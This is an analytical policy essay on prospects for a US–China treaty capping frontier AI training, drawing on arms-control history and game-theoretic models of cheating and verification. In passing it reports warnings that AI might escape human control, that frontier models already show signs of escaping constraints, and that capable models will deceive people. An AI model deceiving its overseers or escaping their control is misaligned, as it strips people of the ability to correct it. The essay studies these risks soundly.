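Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. The Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly over one another's territory to take photographs, scored 36.5, above the average for agreements on the more dangerous weapons. START I (58.7), its successor New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7) scored highest, and all three were between Washington and Moscow.

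Wan and colleagues attribute differences in how strictly agreements were checked to political symmetry. Each superpower had the incentive and the ability to demand strict checks of the other, whereas agreements among many states had weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons. They expect AI agreements to rely mostly on reporting duties, and they expect deep access to models and training data to remain rare.

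Symmetry can't be the whole explanation. The fourth-highest score, 48.8, went to the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, in which Iran accepted the inspections and the other parties offered relief from sanctions. A state may apparently accept one-sided inspections if the reward is large enough. The scores also depend on weights that the team chose, and they measure how strict the rules were on paper, not how well anyone kept them. The data cover only agreements that states concluded, so they can't directly show why others failed.

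*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a companion study from the same event by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, found that nearly 40% of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The study concludes that such agreements need mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. But the superpowers were already highly vulnerable to each other in the 1970s, when Moscow still refused inspectors on its missile bases. The political changes under Gorbachev, and then the end of the Cold War, probably explain more of the 1990s peak.

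### How AI compares

Five conditions seem to have made agreement easier. The Baruch Plan met almost none of them and SALT I met them all:

| Condition | Baruch Plan, 1946 | SALT I, 1972 | A US–China limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough parity | No, only one side had the bomb | Yes | Partly, China is behind |
| Mutual vulnerability | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Countable objects | Partly, uranium and plants | Yes, silos and submarines | Chips, but not algorithms |
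| Few parties | No, twelve governments | Yes, two | Two main powers, plus suppliers |
| Low civilian value | No, hopes for atomic power | Yes | No |

They are not strict requirements, since the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty even though it had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

How unequal strength affects a country's willingness to sign depends on where the treaty sets the limit. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, which is roughly what the Soviet Union complained about in 1946. A cap that the United States and China have both already passed, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, would take more away from the leader, so Washington might be the reluctant side. Even a low cap would leave the leader with more experience, and with more chips unless the treaty also removed those. This does not settle whether China would accept such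 terms today.

An equivalent of mutual vulnerability is harder to find in AI. Once each superpower could destroy the other, each gained little from more missiles and so gave up little by accepting a limit. Nobody knows of a similar point in AI, where a lead might grow into a lasting monopoly. Daley therefore draws methods for AI from arms control without assuming that the strategic situation is the same.

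Hatz describes one possible substitute, in which each country could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure and so deter an attempt to dominate. The danger of AI itself could be another, because if both governments believed that superintelligence would escape control, neither would see an advantage in building it first. But they would have to be persuaded of that danger, whereas in 1972 both governments already knew that hydrogen bombs worked.

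Whether AI has anything inspectors can count is more disputed. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that can be counted and capped. They see it as a general capability and say states compete over its inputs: computing time, engineers, electricity and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They argue that none of these suit inspections or ceilings. (They say an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of their paper with this argument.) They are right about engineers, and about weights, which anyone can copy. They are less convincing about computing time, because it depends on chips.

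Three years earlier, Baker had examined chips and concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than those already managed in nuclear arms control. Almost every state has disclosed the locations of its nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the nuclear inspections that states already accept.

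He attaches two conditions. Engineers would have to develop ways to check chips without revealing the user's data or software. Governments should also start with a limited inspection system that they can expand later. Nuclear inspectors, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all nuclear facilities in a country.

The first condition is the harder one. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman explains that a monitoring tool must collect only the agreed information, and the inspected state must be able to confirm this. The X-ray checks at Votkinsk were simple enough for both sides to understand. Records of chip use are more revealing. Daley warns that even a series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Each side might then disclose less, which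 would leave more doubt about compliance and lead to demands for more access.

Counting the chips inside a country would also miss those it rents abroad. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, in which at least eleven organisations sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's control over key parts of the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. A treaty that counted chips at a few suppliers might get harder to verify over that period.

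The number of parties looks more favourable, since two governments could settle the main terms. They would still need cooperation from the states that make chips or host data centres. Companies own most of the hardware, but under Coe and Vaynman's theory this could help, because inspecting a civilian firm in an open society exposes few military secrets. It would help less if the same cluster also served the armed forces or intelligence agencies, and less in China, where the state keeps far more secret. Identical inspections could therefore expose more secrets in China than in the United States, as intrusive inspections probably would have done in the Soviet Union.

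Of the factors that affected whether the Soviet Union signed, civilian value is the least favorable for an AI agreement. Missile silos had no civilian value, so limiting them cost neither the Soviet nor the American economy anything. In 1946, by contrast, governments expected a great deal from atomic power, and the proposal to put it under foreign management upset people on both sides. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious". American mining interests also lobbied Baruch against it, and he weakened the plan's provision for international ownership of the world's uranium mines.

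Nuclear power later spread under inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries keep their reactors, and inspectors could measure the uranium and plutonium. An AI treaty could similarly leave ordinary use alone and restrict only the largest training runs. Companies could keep selling their existing models, but they and their governments would have to give up the income they expected from better ones.

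## Would China, Russia and the United States accept limits today?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has offered to cap AI development. The two countries have agreed to hold talks about AI risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Russia has opposed binding rules even for autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit that both governments have put in writing. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the White House announced the agreement and an official Chinese summary repeated it. The pledge probably didn't require either side to give up much, and neither can check whether the other keeps it.

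President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef and two new trade boards among the results, but not AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention AI either in his ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to say that the two sides would hold talks on AI. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

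On the day Xi came to Washington in September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). Even so, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for incidents. (Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese account, as War on the Rocks quotes it, said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue" and that AI must stay under human control.

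Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared later that week.

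American officials went further when they spoke to reporters. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

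Bessent may well be right, since China confirmed what he had said in May. But without a written text, the two governments could disagree next year about what they had promised, starting with the meaning of "major". The pledge he described would also restrict only how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep it and still train models of any size.

### China's position

Xi has said repeatedly that AI must remain under human control. At a conference in July 2026 he repeated this and added that countries should oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, which Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) interprets as criticism of American chip export controls. The phrase "human control" commits China to very little, because a government could sincerely believe in it and still build more capable models as fast as it can.

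Chinese officials take the danger seriously enough to warn about it in writing. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources by itself and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, went further and warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. An extract on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), repeated the warning on 27 November.

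Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the post notes that some people may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the term translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

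The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning and do not include a slowdown. Each country would choose its own way of regulating AI within shared red lines, which the essay does not specify. Since rival blocs are unlikely to agree on much soon, it recommends that they first build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It criticizes unnamed countries for export controls and for forming "clubs" outside the United Nations, and argues that these actions have made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment.

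Beijing reacted sharply when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division called for a more moderate pace of AI development in September 2026. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that the state newspaper China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and that a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering". China's own approach relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

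People who think China might accept limits can point to warnings from its scientists. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. These statements show that a Chinese official who wanted a treaty would find expert support at home, but they are weaker evidence that any official wants one.

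China prefers international bodies in which it has a large say. Xi used the 2025 APEC summit to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set rules for AI, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). The organisation opened in Shanghai in 2026.

China's record on arms control is mixed. Besides the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The chemical convention is the most relevant to AI because, by joining it, China accepted international inspections of civilian chemical plants, which are dual-use. But the US State Department has said it cannot certify that China complies. China also signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

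China has been much less willing to discuss the size of its nuclear arsenal. It held official talks with the United States in November 2023, but they stalled. According to Asia Financial, the Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia each had about 1,700 deployed. A freeze would have left China with less than a third as many warheads as either country. The Soviet Union was in a similar position when it refused the Baruch Plan.

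### Russia's position

Russia has voted against even mild UN texts on military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, which called for consultations on autonomous weapons, by 166 votes to 3. Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in opposing it. Later that month the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on military uses of AI in general, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. Russian diplomats argue that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

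On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, with two years to finish, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Russia did not block the decision. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that Russia has resisted binding rules and that the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

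Moscow has also been leaving older arrangements. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a voluntary European agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. KJZZ reported that when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

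None of this shows what Russia would do if the United States and China presented it with a finished AI treaty. Its votes concern weapons, and it has less to lose from a cap on frontier training than those two countries, which lead in such training. MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both start with the United States and China, so Russia could not block either by refusing to join. It would have more power in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which proceed by consensus.

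### The American position

The American record gives little support for the assumption, common in discussions of AI treaties, that Washington would sign and that the worry is Beijing. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, but in February 2025 the Trump administration declined to endorse a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable AI" that 58 countries backed in Paris. Britain declined too, according to TRT World's *The limits of global AI control*. Trump told the APEC summit on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

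A day later he announced the joint guardrails with Xi, describing them as something for "the two of us". The two statements are easier to reconcile if Trump mainly objects to international organisations than if "anything to control" AI includes a deal with China. If so, he might accept an agreement run by two governments more readily than anything negotiated at the UN. China accepts talks between the two countries, but wants its new organisation in Shanghai and the UN to play important parts in global rules. The two governments might therefore disagree about where to negotiate a treaty before they discussed its terms.

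Trump's officials are also divided. Bessent has favoured modest, voluntary guardrails and is hawkish towards China, while the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has supported selling it American chips. If Trump wanted a deal, he would have to decide which of these policies to give up.

Domestic politics could change the American position, though probably not quickly. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting until 2027. But Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty, and ratification would take two-thirds of the Senate. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that the midterm losses had made it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises Xi. Chinese leaders have seen the United States leave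 the ABM and INF treaties, so they may doubt whether an American promise would outlast the president who made it.

### Does the leader or the follower want a deal?

Plan A predicts that China will want an agreement because it is behind. In its scenario, the United States has a significant lead in both AI and compute by 2029, and the extra compute makes the lead grow. Being second becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more powerful, so an enforced tie would be China's best available result.

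"*AI 2040*: Is it Actually a Deal?" questions whether the American lead in AI would persuade China to accept limits. It estimates that American models are about eight months ahead. It is unclear whether that lead will grow, or whether AI will advance so fast that eight months would let one country dominate the other. Even if both were true, Chinese leaders might not believe it. Their country leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and many other technologies, so being a few years behind in one field may not persuade them to accept one of the most invasive deals in history.

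One Plan A author conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the author replied that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, as the side falling behind generally does.

This reply finds one willing party, but a treaty needs two. An invented example shows the difficulty. Score winning the race as 1, losing it as 0 and an enforced tie as ½. Suppose a government thinks that there is a chance d of the race ending in disaster for everyone, and that it would otherwise win with chance p. Racing is then worth (1 − d) × p to it, and it prefers the tie if

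(1 − d) × p < ½.

A follower that gives itself a 30% chance of winning would take the tie even if it saw no danger. A leader that gives itself a 70% chance would refuse unless it put the chance of disaster above about 29%. A follower that gives itself a 60% chance would also refuse unless it put the chance of disaster above about 17%.

The example assumes that the tie would hold and would remove the danger, which makes a deal look better than it is. But a government that dreads losing more than it wants to win would score the tie above ½ and accept it sooner. Either way, fear of losing can't easily persuade both sides at once unless both doubt they would win, whereas a shared fear of AI itself could.

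There is more evidence of confidence than of fear in both capitals. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Mint reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories regard an AI apocalypse as a first-world problem because their models are still months or more behind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested to the newspaper that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things. If she is right, catching up would make Chinese researchers more worried about AI, while also reducing their government's fear of losing.

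Asking for talks can look like an admission of weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each government may therefore wait for the other to ask first, even if both would accept a deal.

### Smaller steps

Many analysts would rather start with exchanging information than with arms control. An article in War on the Rocks compares the September arrangements to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline did not limit weapons, but the United States used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. AI could also cause misunderstandings. The same article mentions an intelligence report from spring 2026 that AI had generated and that was false, and says it almost "started a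 war" between the two countries.

An incident channel would still need rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that it would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites or other systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus the channel on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These subjects are more sensitive than the climate warnings and disaster relief that the *Qiushi* essay recommends, so even a modest exchange could be difficult.

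Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, thinks Beijing is unlikely to accept a pause that Washington dictates, but that the two countries could share information about risks. Her example is a Californian security company that used AI to find a way to take over accounts on WeChat, the app on which much of daily life in China depends. The company told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the problem. Both sides gained and Tencent gave nothing up, so the example is weaker evidence about a training cap, which would require each country to give up something valuable. McGuire thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

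On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The two leading powers, the United States and China, did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

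Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The Prime Minister's Office announced this on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The United States, China and Russia, the governments that matter most to a treaty, all belong to the G20. But it works by consensus, so any of the three could insist on weaker terms.

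## What would tempt a party to cheat?

If the United States and China signed a treaty limiting frontier AI, each would have to keep deciding whether to comply. A party that cheated could gain a lead while the other complied. The temptation to cheat depends on how dangerous the party thinks a race would be, how long it expects a lead to last, and how soon the other side would notice.

### One choice, two games

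*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses a careful or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

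Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x. It pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Some invented numbers show what this means. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that accelerating gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the danger costs 1, the pay-offs are as follows, with the row country's number first:

| Danger costs 1 | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
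|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. Now let the danger cost 3:

| Danger costs 3 | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game. A country that expects its rival to comply has no reason to cheat, because cheating would earn it 5 instead of 6. But if it expects the rival to cheat, it will cheat too, because that earns it 3 instead of 1. With these numbers, it would cheat if it thought the rival was less than two-thirds likely to comply.

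A shorter-lived lead has the same effect as a greater danger. Suppose the danger lowers a country's payoff by only 1, but the losing country soon catches up and receives 8 instead of 2. Accelerating then gains a country 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 it loses to the danger, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

Both governments have to see it that way, though. If Washington rated the danger at 3 and Beijing rated it at 1, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did. Washington would expect this and accelerate too. The same would happen if the ratings were reversed.

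### What governments would have to believe

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out how large the danger has to be. Count a pause by both sides as zero, winning the race with a controllable superintelligence as a gain of W, and losing control of it as a loss of D. If q is the chance of losing control, building while the other side pauses is worth (1 − q)W − qD. A country would rather not cheat if this is negative, which means

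q > W ÷ (W + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make an agreement stable. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to exceed 50%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is a post replying to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners. It quotes his argument that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that had kept its promise could not retaliate afterwards, so Ash thinks a treaty would work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". That figure follows only if leaders think losing control would be at most as bad as winning would be good, which some might. One commenter pointed out that a leader could see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever,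 which would make winning worth a great deal.

Most of the post's evidence that decision-makers fear AI comes from the heads of AI companies, who would not be signing the treaty. Governments may well estimate a lower q than these executives do.

A party's temptation to cheat also depends on how long it thinks a lead would last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the disagreement. Some analysts think superintelligence could locate and destroy an enemy's missile submarines, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, and others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

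Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race: being overtaken, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. In the simple games, the prize and the danger tend to be separate numbers, but the danger of war probably grows with the prize, because a rival that expects to be permanently dominated has a reason to attack first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this connection to argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, racing is so dangerous that both sides should prefer mutual restraint. They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

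*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that governments care about relative strength. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, any country that slows down alone loses security, and the race is always a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, which makes this result almost inevitable. The paper justifies the formula by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, whereas loss of control lies in the future. Some governments may think this way, but the mathematics does not test whether they do.

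### Leaders and followers

Whether a country is ahead or behind in the race also affects how tempted it is to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower that can each race or pause. In the model, if a country races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses can still win, but is less likely to.

Their formulas give thresholds for two equal rivals when the prize goes entirely to the winner and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Each would cheat on a paused rival if it thought a catastrophe was less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they would be in an assurance game, in which each would pause if it expected the other to pause but race if it expected the other to race. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

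If one country is ahead and has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, its threshold for keeping a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.4, while the follower's rises to about 2.8. The leader has little to gain by cheating because it expects to win anyway, but for the follower, cheating may be the only way to take the lead. Based on these numbers, China would be more likely to cheat if it stays behind, as is usually feared, but the United States would be more likely to cheat if China overtakes it.

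### When danger stops deterring

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger does not restrain countries from deploying AGI. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and each country expects the other to deploy as soon as it can. A catastrophe would hit both countries whoever caused it, so holding back would not protect either one, and the harm cancels out of the decision. Tan calls the conditions in which countries deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Even a serious AI accident would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

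This is compatible with Abraham and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the same cancellation appears in the two tables above. If the rival accelerates, a country gains 2 more by accelerating than by being careful, whether the danger lowers its payoff by 1 or 3. Fear of catastrophe can therefore help sustain an agreement that both sides expect to last, but it does little once each expects the other to race. Both models assume that a second reckless project adds nothing to the danger of the first, which probably understates the value of holding back. Still, a government that wanted to use public fear of AI to get a treaty would do better to act before the race reached its last stage.

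### How much detection removes the temptation?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any AI arms control would be extremely unstable because breakout is too easy. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan quantifies the problem by modeling a pause between a leader and a follower. Gan assumes that both face a prisoner's dilemma, so each would cheat if nobody were watching.

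The pay-offs come from a few assumptions. Gan values survival at 1 and control over the world's strategic future at 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing AI costs 0.8. For each country this gives:

| Outcome | Calculation | Pay-off |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
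| It breaks out and the rival does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose one party cheats, and the other has a chance q of finding out while it can still respond. If it does find out, it restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 as well. If nobody finds out in time, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating is therefore worth 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) on average, and it gains nothing over compliance if

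1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5.

Solving this gives q ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Such a low figure is enough because, compared with complying, a cheater loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if not.

It also means that an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time. The other party is safe only if its rival makes the same calculation and acts on it. A government might still cheat if it valued winning more than Gan assumes, or if it never made the calculation, as seems to have happened with the Krasnoyarsk radar.

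The chance of detection depends on how intensively the parties monitor each other and how long they have to respond. In Gan's model, a breakout produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month. Over a response window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is

q = 1 − e^(−mw).

To reach 32%, m × w must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least about 0.032, so a finding must take no more than about 31 months on average.

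Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. At the start of the pause this is 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from a race. Neither country would pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is the whole gain from cooperating, so m cannot exceed about 0.0556. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. If it is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

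The same ceiling limits how reliably the parties can detect a breakout. Spending everything they gained from the deal on monitoring would give them only a 49% chance of catching one within 12 months. A 90% chance would cost more than three times what they gain. A government that demanded near-certain detection, as some American critics of the nuclear test limits did, would not sign on these terms.

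### Why the window shrinks

The follower in Gan's example starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader's advances, which supply 81% of its progress at first. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. Those 12 months are the leader's response window. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so the 12 months are an input rather than a finding.

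During a pause that both sides honour, neither country's models improve, but they keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A secret project that begins two years into the pause therefore has 16 times as many chips and does its own research four times as fast. It starts from the same distance behind the leader but covers the distance sooner:

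| Month of the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Pay-off left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the 6.89-month minimum after month 18.9. From then on, the parties could still deter cheating, but doing so would be so burdensome that they would rather race. This happens even though neither has broken any rule and the gap between their models is the same as on the first day.

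How long the agreement holds depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it holds through month 31.8. After that, the planned three-year pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so this kind of breakout no longer applies. At double the cost, the agreement cannot start. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a finding of cheating, the agreement holds through month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needs two, through month 10.9. It also holds only through month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

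This is a problem for Plan A, which would let the number of chips grow throughout a five-year pause. Forethought warned that the extra chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In Gan's model, they also make a collapse more likely, because they increase the temptation to cheat while the deal holds. A treaty that also capped chips would keep the window open longer, though probably not indefinitely, because algorithms would keep improving.

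A pause is harder to keep when the two countries are roughly equal, even though rough parity made SALT I easier to sign. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the minimum window from the first day, so the two countries could not sustain an agreement unless monitoring became cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum window would fall to 3.45 months and they could at least begin a pause.

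Gan also suggests that the parties could make the agreement last longer by committing to equal amounts of safety research and verifying it along with the pause. In the example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe under compliance from 10% to 6.8%. The value of restraint rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and the agreement holds through month 25.5.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the pay-offs as illustrations, and the results change a lot if they are wrong. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the parties would need a 50% chance of detection. That is slightly more than would be feasible even with a 12-month window, so there would be no agreement. If it were worth only 2.8, they would need a 17% chance, and the minimum window would fall to 3.3 months. This is one reason to make a large lead harder to build, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled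 Guarantees* (2025) recommends to make cheating less worthwhile.

The assumed level of danger matters just as much. Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the model's own simulation of AI development, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat works from the start, but restraint gains so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

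So none of these dates is a forecast. The direction of change is more reliable, because in all of Gan's variants where the parties have a response window, the window gets shorter as compute grows.

The model also leaves out some things that would make an agreement harder. It counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. It assumes every finding is true and public. Under Gan's rules, a mistaken accusation like the American ones over the 150-kiloton test limit would restart the race.

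Gan also assumes that the leader has lost its position once a cheating follower passes its frozen models, which probably overstates the urgency. In the simulation, a leader that waits the full three years before restarting still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is decisive only if it can use its temporary lead before then, for example to coerce the leader.

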